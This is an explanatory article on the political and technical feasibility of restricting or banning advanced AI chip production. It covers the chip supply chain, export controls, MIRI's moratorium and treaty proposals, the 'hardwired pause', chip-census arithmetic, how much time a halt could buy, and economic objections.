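# The political feasibility of restricting or banning advanced AI chip production

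## What limiting AI chip production would involve, and what political feasibility means

Proposals to restrict or ban the production of advanced AI chips aim to slow the development of more capable AI by limiting the hardware developers need. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to ban production entirely. Others would allow production but control where the chips go or what they do. Critics think any limit on production would do more harm than good, or could never pass. Much of the debate is about political feasibility, meaning whether governments, especially those of the United States and China, would ever adopt such a limit and keep to it. Judging this requires knowing what the chips are, who makes them, and what people mean by "infeasible".

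### AI chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor specialised for the parallel arithmetic behind large AI models, chiefly multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers). An ordinary computer processor works quickly through a few streams of instructions, while an AI chip does thousands of simple multiplications at once. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centers. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the danger of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work), says that current AI chips differ from smartphone chips, for example, in having a large amount of very fast memory and components specialised for multiplying matrices.

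Developers use these chips for training, which produces or improves a model, and for inference, which runs a finished model to get answers. During training, the chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word with the real one, calculate how much each of the model's billions of internal numbers (its "weights") contributed to the error, and adjust them all slightly. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Because the chips must keep exchanging results, developers pack them into large clusters with fast connections. During inference, the weights stay fixed, and separate requests can go to separate machines.

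William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, estimated in an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips at a single site for perhaps four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Answering one user's question takes a tiny fraction of that computing power.

The same GPU can be used for both training and inference, which makes it hard to limit only training. The distinction between the two has also become less clear. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* describes American export policy as based on the belief that ever-larger training runs drive progress, and points out that inference has also become central to improving what models can do. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats restricting training, inference and post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product) as separate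 powers a government might need. Restricting training alone would not prevent the use of a dangerous model that already exists.

Chips attract regulators because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to control. Code and data can be copied at almost no cost, and researchers change employers. Chips are expensive physical objects made in very few factories. Fithian told Nautilus that they also leave a long paper trail through sales records and tax returns. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that states could probably find and monitor every relevant data center as long as training a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips.

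That condition may not last. Improvements in method, known as algorithmic progress, reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability, so a fixed number of chips can do more each year. A limit on production also does nothing by itself about chips already sold, which would keep working until they wore out or somebody switched them off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them.

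### The supply chain

Making a semiconductor can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Most of those steps have several suppliers, but a few have only one or three.

The chain starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. *Building the Pause Button*, a guide to the chain by the campaign group PauseAI, estimates that they cost about $200 million each. They would also be hard to smuggle, since one machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint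 article by the economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday.

ASML in turn depends on a single optics supplier, the German firm Zeiss. EUV light does not pass through glass lenses, so the machines steer it with extremely precise mirrors from Zeiss. China has tried harder than any other country to build the whole supply chain domestically. Fithian thinks Chinese firms can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still need parts from abroad.

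The next step is fabricating the logic die, the part of the chip that does the calculating. Epoch AI estimates that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) accounts for about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

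The logic die depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside it, to supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make HBM. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026); the total exceeds 100% because of rounding. Samsung may since have taken the lead. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung earned $8.7 billion from HBM in the third quarter, against SK hynix's $7.6 billion, though Bernstein worked from Korean export statistics and the companies had yet to publish their results. For a regulator, the ranking matters less than the number of firms, which has stayed at three. HBM also makes up most of the component cost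 of AI chips, with memory's share rising from 52% to 63% between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). An analyst in I-Connect007's *Advanced Packaging Key to AI Chip Performance as Moore's Law Slows* estimates that Taiwanese companies did about 77% of the packaging for data center AI chips in 2024, or 90% excluding memory stack assembly, which happens mostly in South Korea. He expects the 77% share to fall to about 70% in 2030, so new competitors should reduce Taiwan's dominance only slowly.

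Design is the first stage of production and the most competitive. Nvidia designs the large majority of AI chips, and the analyst firm Creative Strategies, in *Masters of the Supply Chain*, estimates its share of CoWoS packaging output in 2026 at roughly half. AMD is its main rival in selling chips to other companies. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design chips for their own data centers, as do Alibaba and Huawei in China. A new designer can appear within a few years, but it will still have to compete for the same memory and packaging as everyone else unless its design does without them.

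A limit on HBM or CoWoS packaging would fall almost entirely on AI chips, while a limit on advanced logic fabrication would fall mainly on products unrelated to frontier AI. The best evidence for this is Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most advanced logic goes into phones, computers and networking gear. The packaging share had fallen to roughly 80–85% as TSMC added capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

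A rule based on HBM would miss some AI chips, however. The American firm Cerebras makes a chip the size of a wafer, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, and AI Central's *Hardwired* notes that it can handle training as well as inference. Any legal definition of an AI chip would need regular revision, and manufacturers would have a strong incentive to design around it.

A factory can also keep making AI chips for much longer than the few years each chip typically lasts. For this reason, the draft treaty in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips. The concern is that a country could join, build up a supply chain and then leave.

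### From export controls to a full halt

Governments could intervene in several ways short of closing factories. In rough order from mild to drastic:

- Export controls limit who may buy chips or the machines that make them. These are law today. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and HBM to China, and the Netherlands requires permits for exports of EUV machines.
- Chip location tracking would oblige sellers to check that chips stay where the buyer promised to keep them. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require this for advanced AI chips, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by advocates of the bill, stresses that its text rules out kill switches and spyware.
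- Caps on training compute would set a ceiling on the computing power that developers may spend on new models. A simple version in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would have companies devote all of their computing power to inference for a time. No major government has imposed such a cap.
- A data center moratorium would stop the building of new data centers and leave chip factories alone. Some American localities have voted for temporary stops of this kind, but there is no national one.
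- Inference-only production would replace chips that can train frontier models with chips designed to run approved models and to be impractical for training new ones. This is the core of the "hardwired pause", a proposal that more than two dozen researchers published in October 2026. No country requires it.
- A full halt, or chip production moratorium, would stop the making of new advanced AI chips of every kind. *We Need a Hardware Moratorium Now* is one call for it. No country has enacted one.

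American policy has lately moved away from the stricter kind of export control. Washington withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited companies from a middle tier of countries to 100,000 top-end chips by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. Nothing in current law requires factories to make fewer AI chips, and the remaining export controls have affected who gets chips far more than how many are made. When the United States closed the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), American designers were raising their own orders, and by the second half of 2025 the four largest were taking nearly the whole supply, Epoch AI found.

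Part of the hardware for the inference-only option exists. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, sells a card with one small language model fixed permanently in its silicon. The company claims the card is very fast, but nobody had published an independent test when AI Central described it. A chip that can run only one model loses its value when a better model appears. Mint's three contributors concede this but reply that a pause on new models would remove the problem. A chip that runs many approved models but resists training is harder to engineer than the Taalas card, because the restriction has to withstand a determined owner's attempts to bypass it.

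More drastic measures would not necessarily work faster. A production halt would close a large part of an industry, but the leading developers could still train on millions of existing chips for several years unless governments controlled those too, whereas a cap on training compute would affect them at once. Serious proposals therefore combine several measures. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes prohibiting dangerous training, gathering all large clusters into monitored data centers and tracking production so that new chips go only there, while people continue to use existing models. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements, of which six include tracking chip production and only two include capping it. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a ban on all new AI chips is the fallback if monitoring fails, because a ban would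 sacrifice the benefits of using the chips for other purposes.

### Technical feasibility, political feasibility and desirability

People who disagree about a chip moratorium are often answering different questions. Technical feasibility is whether governments could carry out and enforce a measure if they wanted to. Political feasibility is how likely they are to adopt it and keep it if serious actors try, given the interests, institutions and beliefs of the people involved. Desirability is whether the measure would do more good than harm. Someone can reasonably think a halt is technically easy, politically unlikely and a bad idea, or take the opposite view on any of the three.

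The technical literature is mostly open about assessing technical rather than political feasibility. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that governments could halt production of new chips because only a handful of fabrication plants, packaging sites, memory makers and EUV suppliers exist, but they state that they leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of the analysis. They also expect the search for hidden chips to become unworkable as the number needed for a violation falls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes its draft treaty as technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. Neither paper is evidence that a halt is politically feasible.

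The two kinds of feasibility affect each other. Neither the United States nor China is likely to stop if it cannot check that the other has stopped. Better ways to verify compliance therefore make a deal easier to win domestic support for, as well as easier to enforce.

In *Political Feasibility* (2012), the political philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. They treat feasibility as a relation between particular agents, actions and outcomes in a particular historical setting, so the question "is a chip halt feasible?" is incomplete until someone specifies for whom, by what means and when. They propose two tests. The categorical test rules out any outcome that conflicts with a hard constraint, such as logic or the laws of nature. The comparative test ranks the remaining outcomes by how likely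 the agents are to succeed if they try, given soft constraints. These are economic, institutional and cultural obstacles that make success less likely but not impossible, and that people can sometimes change.

Almost all the obstacles to a chip moratorium are soft constraints, including Nvidia's revenue, American elections, and Chinese suspicion of American motives. Soft constraints can still last for decades.

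The phrase "given that the agents try" carries a lot of weight here. David Wiens objects in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* that an account which assumes the attempt cannot capture many ordinary judgments of feasibility, because often the obstacle is whatever keeps people from trying at all. The objection fits this case well, since no major government is trying to stop chip production. The practical answer is to keep the attempt as a separate term:

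$$P(\text{lasting halt}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{kept} \mid \text{adopted})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a serious attempt to halt production, a 30% chance that the attempt succeeds if there is one, and a 50% chance that the halt lasts long enough to matter if it succeeds. The overall probability is 1.5%, but given a serious attempt it is 15%. A sceptic who quotes the smaller figure and a campaigner who quotes the larger one could therefore argue about feasibility even if they agree on every fact.

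The word "infeasible" is similarly loose. The claim that it is infeasible to stop the production of chips that can train frontier models might mean three things. The first is that a halt is impossible, whoever attempts it. The supply chain is strong evidence against that, since a few governments have authority over the firms that matter. (A ban on all training by anyone would be harder to enforce, and Mint accepts that nobody may ever detect a person training a small model on one computer.) The second is that a halt is unlikely today because the governments in question don't want one. That is true as of late 2026, but an election or a disaster could make it false within months. The third is that a halt is unlikely even if people try. A US president who wanted one would still need Congress, the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and some arrangement with China, and would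 face opposition from some of the richest companies in the world. The useful evidence for judging this third claim is how similar efforts have fared, since neither supply chain data nor current polls can settle it.

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith count both reaching an outcome and keeping it as parts of feasibility. A halt to chip production may well be harder to keep than to reach. It would make existing chips scarcer and more valuable every year, which would raise the reward for cheating or leaving, while algorithmic progress would lower the number of chips a cheater needs. The hardwired pause is meant to last about ten years, which would include at least two American presidential elections, and any of them could bring in an administration that wants to leave.

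The desirability of a measure needs its own argument, but it is not entirely separate from feasibility, because one way a measure becomes feasible is that people come to see it as desirable. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats the feasibility and the desirability of restraint as the two hard questions, and holds that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world.

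### The Overton window

Commentators often discuss political will in terms of the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without losing public standing. Joseph Overton developed the idea in the mid-1990s at the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank that promotes free-market policy. Prospective donors wanted to know why they should fund a think tank, which could not pass laws, instead of political campaigns. According to the Mackinac Center, he answered that politicians do not have that much power either, because they can pass only a narrow set of ideas, limited by what is popular, "or at least their sense of it".

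If politicians misjudge what voters would accept, a policy can be outside the Overton window even when a majority supports it.

The Center's example of a shift in the window is Prohibition. A few generations ago, federal law banned the sale of alcohol in the United States, but virtually no politician would propose that today. The case also shows that political feasibility involves more than the window. Prohibition was inside the window and passed, but it lasted less than fourteen years. A policy can be respectable and still fail because an industry blocks it or another country refuses to sign an agreement. The window describes what politicians can safely say they support, which mostly affects whether anyone seriously attempts a policy.

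According to the Mackinac Center, politicians can occasionally shift the Overton window by endorsing a policy outside it, but they usually follow it, and it moves as social values and norms slowly evolve. Some advocates of limits on chips are counting on much faster change. Holliday told Nautilus that political willingness is possibly the hardest part of the hardwired pause, and that if cyberattacks escalated enough to cripple critical infrastructure, policymakers' sense of which options are reasonable "might change rapidly".

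## The case for halting production of AI chips

Most people who want governments to halt AI chip production believe that AI far more capable than today's could escape human control, possibly killing everyone, and that developers do not yet know how to prevent this. They target new hardware rather than research, training runs or finished models because chip factories are few, huge and easy to see. One government can therefore check whether another has shut its factories down without trusting it or inspecting its computers.

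### Why advocates target factories

An early version of the argument, which circulated on the online forum LessWrong in about 2023, compares AI chips to enriched uranium. Research took less than 10% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Producing the uranium and plutonium was the hard and expensive part, and it took an industrial effort about as large as car manufacturing at the time. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons therefore concentrate on materials, since governments cannot erase the knowledge of how a bomb works.

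Proponents argue that chip production is easier to stop than AI research. The basic design of a language model is simple enough to fit on a napkin, and if governments persuaded 99% of AI researchers to stop, the remaining 1% could carry on and might still cause a catastrophe. Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of thousands of people in many industries and countries, and a blockage at almost any stage halts the process. A regulator could therefore stop production without persuading most of those people.

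The forum proposal was to ban faster SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data") processors, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, as GPUs do. The proposal's premise was that a ban would do little harm to other industries, because SIMD processors have few large uses besides AI, video games and cryptocurrency mining. SIMD would not work as a legal category, because the ordinary processors in laptops and phones also contain SIMD units. The uranium comparison is also limited, because weapons-grade uranium has very few civilian uses, whereas companies use the same GPUs to serve customers and to train new models.

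Controlling models after developers have trained them looks even less promising to advocates. *We Need a Hardware Moratorium Now* points out that nobody can recall a model's weights once they leak, and that every known technique for removing safety training works as well on a stolen model as on an openly published one. The essay cites RAND, an American research organisation, which concluded that no AI lab is close to having the security it would need against the most capable states. This is a good argument for preventing the next model instead of trying to guard it, but a weaker one for halting chip production, since a thief could run today's models on existing chips.

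The idea became a definite plan in July 2025, when *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* described a "Chip Production Moratorium". The paper was written by Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on the dangers of superintelligence. They expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. They thought the hardware needed for dangerous AI might not exist yet, in which case halting chip production would prevent it from being built.

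The MIRI researchers' plan also avoids the hardest part of most AI agreements. Inspectors enforcing a cap on training have to work out what a running chip is doing, whereas a rival state checking a production halt only has to confirm that a few dozen advanced fabrication plants (fabs) are making no new cutting-edge chips. Satellite images and electricity readings can show whether a fab is running, and the researchers think rival states could check this independently and "with ease". They add that one government could impose a halt on its own as a last resort, though they suspect the possibility alone would push rivals towards an agreement.

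The three researchers also graded how ready the technology is for each measure a halt might need. "High" means they see no technological hurdle, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means no working prototype exists.

| Measure | Technological readiness |
|---|---|
| Shut down fabs in a way others can verify | High |
| Watch for the construction of new fabs | High |
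| Track chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Monitor or restrict chips at the data center | High |
| Inspect working fabs | Medium |
| Restrict chip-making equipment and materials | Medium |
| Make inference-only hardware | Medium |
| Define and ban research that speeds up algorithmic progress | Medium |
| Monitor chip use through features built into the chip | Low |
| Monitor chip use through software | Low |

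These preliminary estimates, made by people who favour building the ability to halt AI, support the central claim only in part. Verifiably shutting a fab gets the top grade, but so does monitoring at the data center, for example with kill switches or limits on the connections between chips. The methods that lag behind are those that would work from inside the chip or its software.

A bigger problem with the claim that a halt is easy to verify is that it applies best to a fab that has closed completely. Few governments would close a fab to stop AI chip production, since AI chips make up only about an eighth of the world's advanced logic production. If the fab stays open to make phone processors, satellite images cannot show whether it is also making AI chips, so inspectors have to go inside. MIRI's researchers grade that as medium. A government could avoid much of this difficulty by instead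 closing the lines that make high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging, because nearly all of their output goes into AI chips. This would come closest to the simple check that advocates describe.

### Krueger's argument and MIRI's draft treaty

In a January 2026 USA Today opinion article, *No, AI isn't inevitable. We should stop it while we can*, David Krueger called for an international halt to advanced AI development. Krueger is an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and founder of Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI risks. His demands included ending production of advanced AI chips, for which he identified TSMC and ASML as the critical companies, and banning or limiting data center construction. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that he considers ending advanced chip production the most robust way to stop the race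 to superintelligence.

Krueger gave his reasons at greater length in a blog post that April, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*. He had just seen a documentary that offered two options for AI, "Lock It Down" or "Let It Rip". He took the first to mean a government that spies on everyone, and the second to mean terrorists with biological weapons. He argues that governments can avoid both by getting rid of the chips and the factories that make them. As long as the hardware exists and dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper to build, governments have to watch more and more people to be sure nobody builds it. Without the hardware, he thinks, they might need to watch only the people who know how to make advanced chips.

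He wants governments to compensate the companies they close and to buy back unregistered chips, perhaps well above the market price. Buybacks give owners of hidden chips a reason to come forward, which inspections alone do not. He expects that if AI hardware went back to what it was a decade ago, consumers would lose little except AI itself, because phones and laptops have barely improved lately. He gives no figures for this claim, which leaves out businesses that now depend on AI.

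Much of the case for a halt rests on Krueger's fear that governments which do nothing now will later drift into mass surveillance or, after a sudden disaster, bomb one another's data centers. Early control of a few factories is therefore much easier to justify to readers who expect governments to end up controlling AI harshly anyway than to those who expect AI to stay manageable. Krueger concedes that his plan becomes less effective every year as chips accumulate, chip-making knowledge spreads and openly available models improve.

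Dismantling the industry would also be hard to undo. Krueger notes that no single TSMC employee knows how to make the company's most advanced chips; only the whole organisation does. He thinks this is why Chinese industrial espionage has not managed to copy TSMC. It also suggests that if the organisation broke up, a government could not simply rebuild it once AI became safe. The MIRI researchers list reversibility among the things that a halt should preserve, which counts against a plan that scatters TSMC's staff.

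MIRI's more detailed proposal, a draft agreement published in November 2025, does not start with a halt to production. The regime in *The Closing Window* builds on this draft and includes a training ban, production tracking and data center monitoring. States would also restrict research that makes the ban less effective, and monitoring devices would guard against tampering. If anyone created a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well, either by looking for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons or doing AI research, or by verifying that the chips ran only approved models.

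The treaty keeps the benefits of new chips and bans them only as a fallback, but it relies on the checks inside data centers that the moratorium was meant to make unnecessary. The choice between the two depends mostly on how much one trusts monitoring tools that engineers have not finished.

### The hardwired pause step by step

The hardwired pause, which Krueger helped to devise with researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere, tries to keep most of the economic value of AI while still stopping the chips that matter for training. Its co-authors have described the following steps in Nautilus and Mint:

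1. Governments stop the production of training-capable chips, the kind that Nvidia sells for large data centers. They support this with controls on chip sales, on advanced lithography machines and on refined rare earths.
2. They find and register the training-capable chips that already exist.
3. They verify that owners are not using those chips for training, partly by having them set up the machines in ways that make training hard.
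4. Manufacturers start making inference-only chips. As production grows, governments phase out the old chips so that nobody can use them to restart the race.
5. States may allow a few "scientific preserves", research sites under international control where scientists could use training-capable chips for work that they declare openly.

An inference-only chip is possible because only training needs the operations that calculate errors and change weights. Holliday told Nautilus that such a chip would restrict the operations specific to training, and that designers could also make it run only models that had passed safety standards. They could do this with code signing, a familiar method in which a device checks a cryptographic signature before it runs a program. Alternatively, a manufacturer can build one model's weights into the chip's wiring, where no software can change them.

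The market for wired-in models is already growing without any law. In August 2026 AMD agreed to buy Taalas, which makes such chips, according to Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference*. The analysts it interviewed were sceptical because the chips could quickly become obsolete, and because companies that want to run several models for different tasks on the same machines would need separate chips for each. A pause on new models would address the first concern but not the second. Taalas can adapt its design to a new model by changing two metal layers, but only for chips that have not yet left the factory.

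Krueger (2026) adds in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that inference-only chips would have a security advantage, because a thief or smuggler could not use them to advance the frontier. This would improve on export controls, under which every smuggled GPU can be used for training, but only if thieves could not bypass the restriction that limits the chips to inference. Nobody has demonstrated such a restriction for a chip that can run many models.

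Factories would need time to produce inference-only chips in quantity, and until then the world would run its AI services on the old training-capable ones. The pause would therefore depend most on verification in its first years, when the verification tools are least mature. Fithian says that researchers are still developing these tools and that they will probably take some time to become solid. He argues that even an imperfect tool might catch the violation worth worrying about, because training a model like GPT-6 Astra would require an evader to disguise what a whole giant data center was doing for months.

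The plan also leaves one route to progress partly open. Holliday is right that an AI system could not train a successor on inference-only chips. But existing models could still use those chips to research better training methods, and anyone with hidden training chips could then apply the results. A large new supply of inference chips would make such research cheaper. A hardwired pause would therefore probably need some rule against it. The MIRI researchers suggest that developers could train models to refuse work that speeds up AI research, and *The Closing Window* includes AI research among the activities that inspectors might have to detect.

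### How many chips could escape the count

Krueger reports that the group's analysis "suggests more than 99.9 percent of existing chips could be located and governed". Fithian told Nautilus that chips can be traced through sales and tax records. An American company that buys $10 million of computers will tell the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. Compliance is therefore high even among companies that dislike regulation.

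The exact percentage matters greatly. The calculations below use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide and Fithian's figure of 100,000 chips for an Astra-sized training run.

| Share of chips found | Chips missing | Compared with an Astra-sized run |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | about 20,000 | one fifth of the chips needed |
| 99.5% | about 100,000 | just enough |
| 99% | about 200,000 | enough for two runs |
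| 78% | about 4.5 million | enough for 45 runs |

The last row is the share that Epoch could trace to owners. Governments should do much better than an outside research group, since they can demand sales and tax records. But they would have to trace nearly all the chips, because even a census that found 99% of them could leave enough for an evader to match today's frontier.

The table overstates the danger in one way. Missing chips would start out scattered among many owners, and somebody would have to gather them secretly into a building with enough power and cooling to run them. Krueger argues that such data centers are hard to hide. But tax records, though good evidence about honest companies, reveal little about smuggled chips or chips that a government hides. The 99.9% figure is best read as the group's estimate of what a determined, cooperative effort could achieve. No government has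 tried to count its AI chips this precisely, and Mint itself warns that a pause might collapse without a sufficiently comprehensive census.

### How much time a halt would buy

Holliday describes a stop of "maybe 10 years" and expects the full ten only if the United States and China both take part. In Mint, he and his co-authors say that a pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. A simple calculation shows that this rate largely determines how long a pause could last.

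Start with a plain production halt, without any control of existing chips. The computing power that matters for AI capabilities is roughly the stock of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, a product known as effective compute. If the stock grows by a factor $h$ each year and efficiency by a factor $a$, the number of years to reach a gain of $G$ is:

$$T = \frac{\log G}{\log h + \log a}$$

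MIRI's expected tenfold growth in two years means $h = \sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 a year. A production halt sets $h$ to 1, so only methods improve. Nobody knows how much more effective compute dangerous AI would need, but this example assumes a 1,000-fold gain. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, so the example uses both a low figure and a high one.

| Algorithmic progress | Years if chip stocks keep growing | Years if stocks stay the same | Delay |
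|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 3.1 | 6.3 | 3.2 years |
| 60x a year | 1.3 | 1.7 | about 4 months |

Halting chip production would double the time available if AI methods improve 3x a year. If they improve 60x a year, a halt would make little difference because better methods would account for most of the progress.

Neither result is close to the claim in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that controls on existing chips and on research "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades". A halt would delay the same 1,000-fold gain by twenty years only if methods improved by no more than about 1.3x a year. If they improved by 3x a year, dangerous AI would have to require more than a billion billion times today's effective compute. The claim is hedged, and it could be true if progress depends on hardware far more than this calculation assumes.

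The calculation treats algorithmic progress as independent of new chips, but researchers discover better methods partly by running experiments, and the benefits of many methods appear only at large scale. With no new chips, progress would probably slow. If a halt cut it from 3x to about 1.7x a year, which is half the exponential rate, the 1,000-fold gain would take 12.6 years instead of the 3.1 it would take without a halt, a delay of more than nine years. For a twenty-year delay, the halt would have to remove about three quarters of the exponential rate. AI systems that do research themselves could counter this slowdown by speeding up progress on existing chips.

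Developers could also shift existing chips to training. Tripling the share of chips used for training would give them as much as one year of algorithmic progress at 3x per year. Chips would also gradually wear out, and losing half of them would set developers back by about seven and a half months. These effects are small compared with the uncertainty about algorithmic progress.

If MIRI's growth forecast was right, the world had about five times as much computing power from AI chips in December 2026 as in July 2025, when the plan appeared. In the same model, at 3x a year, a halt begun in December 2026 would therefore gain about a year and a half less time than one begun in July 2025. This supports the view of Krueger and the MIRI researchers that a halt works best early. It also means that arguments written in 2025 are somewhat too optimistic about a halt now.

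The hardwired pause should do better than a plain halt because it also takes existing chips out of training. While everyone complies, frontier training stops except for what the preserves allow. An evader with hidden chips could still get past the frontier, given enough time. Suppose one evader gathered all 20,000 chips missed by a census that found 99.9% of them, and wanted 1,000 times the effective compute of Astra. With a fifth of Astra's hardware, the evader would need methods to become 5,000 times more efficient. That would take about 7.8 years if efficiency grew 3x a year, and about 2.1 years if it grew 60x a year.

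The pause would hold for ten years against this evader only if methods improved by no more than about 2.3x a year. That is not far below the lower of the two rates in the example, and a pause that deprived researchers of training chips might well slow progress that much. A ten-year pause is therefore believable if algorithmic progress is moderate and the census succeeds. If progress is close to 60x a year, no plausible census would make the pause last that long, and governments would have to restrict research too.

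### What happens when a pause ends

A halt to production also has an advantage over a pause that only stops training. If factories keep making chips while developers wait, unused computing power accumulates, which researchers call a compute overhang. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this problem in Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. The two countries' chip stocks grow throughout the pause. Even if stocks only doubled every year, they would be 32 times larger after five years. A country that secretly breaks the agreement can therefore reach the paused frontier in less time each year, even though the gap in capability has not changed, and inspectors would have less time to notice the violation and respond.

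Stopping production keeps additional chips from shortening that time, although better methods would still shorten it. It also limits the rush that the AI Futures Project worries would follow when an agreement expires. The hardwired pause limits this rush more than a simple production halt, because governments phase out the old training chips and the new ones are useless for catching up. However, the factories would keep running and their staff would keep their skills, so a government that left the agreement could return to making training-capable chips far sooner than under Krueger's plan to dismantle the industry.

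It is unclear how dangerous the overhang is. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a lab that pauses while its computing power keeps growing and then catches up. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to a measure of accumulated risk during the pause but subtracts 0.201 afterwards, because the lab spends less time holding each of the later, more dangerous models. So an early pause reduces overall risk even with an overhang, while a pause that starts after about month 13 increases it. The result assumes that the risk of each step forward rises only in proportion to speed. If a fast catch-up is more dangerous than that, the reduction could disappear. The overhang argument for stopping chip production is strongest for people who think this is likely, or who worry more about a rival cheating during the pause than about a lab hurrying after it.

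### The conditions its authors attach

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who co-wrote the hardwired pause proposal, warn in Mint that fabs would need strict monitoring and that policymakers in Washington and Beijing may lack the patience to cooperate for long enough. They see a real temptation to defect, which grows as more efficient training makes cheating easier to hide. They also expect the companies that own today's frontier models to become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them, since no competitor could train a better model. That would give a few powerful companies a reason to support a pause and many others a reason to fight it.

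Their study also rests on a generous assumption. Holliday told Nautilus that the group only examined a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can be confident the other is doing so. When the co-authors call a pause feasible and sustainable, they are mainly estimating whether it would hold once the two governments had chosen it. They say much less about how the governments would reach that choice, which Holliday thinks may be the hardest part.

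## The case against: economic cost, industry power and legal limits

American opponents of a halt doubt that the US government would ever choose one, or that it should. They argue that a halt would cost too much, that the industry could defeat it in Congress, that it would face trouble in court, and that it would entrench the companies already leading the market.

### What people, investors and regions would lose

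In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. John Villasenor replied in a Brookings Institution article that a government moratorium would delay progress in drug development, medical diagnosis, weather forecasting, education and legal services, along with other benefits that nobody could foresee. His argument is stronger against the hardwired pause, which would last about twenty times as long. If a ten-year ban on models more powerful than GPT-4 had started in 2023, none of today's leading models would exist.

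Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that a pause would also weaken security, because cyberattacks are already constant and Americans need the best models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do.

Advocates of a halt answer that people would keep the models they already have. But those models run on the same chips, so if all production stopped, the fixed stock would limit how many people could use them, and prices would rise with demand. Allowing production of inference-only chips would remove that limit, though people would still lose whatever better models developers would have built in the meantime.

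Whether that loss is worth accepting depends mainly on how much danger a pause removes. Suppose that the missing models would have raised incomes by a share $s$, on average, over a pause of $D$ years, and that a catastrophe would cost the average person $L$ years of income. The pause breaks even if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by:

$$\Delta p = \frac{s \times D}{L}$$

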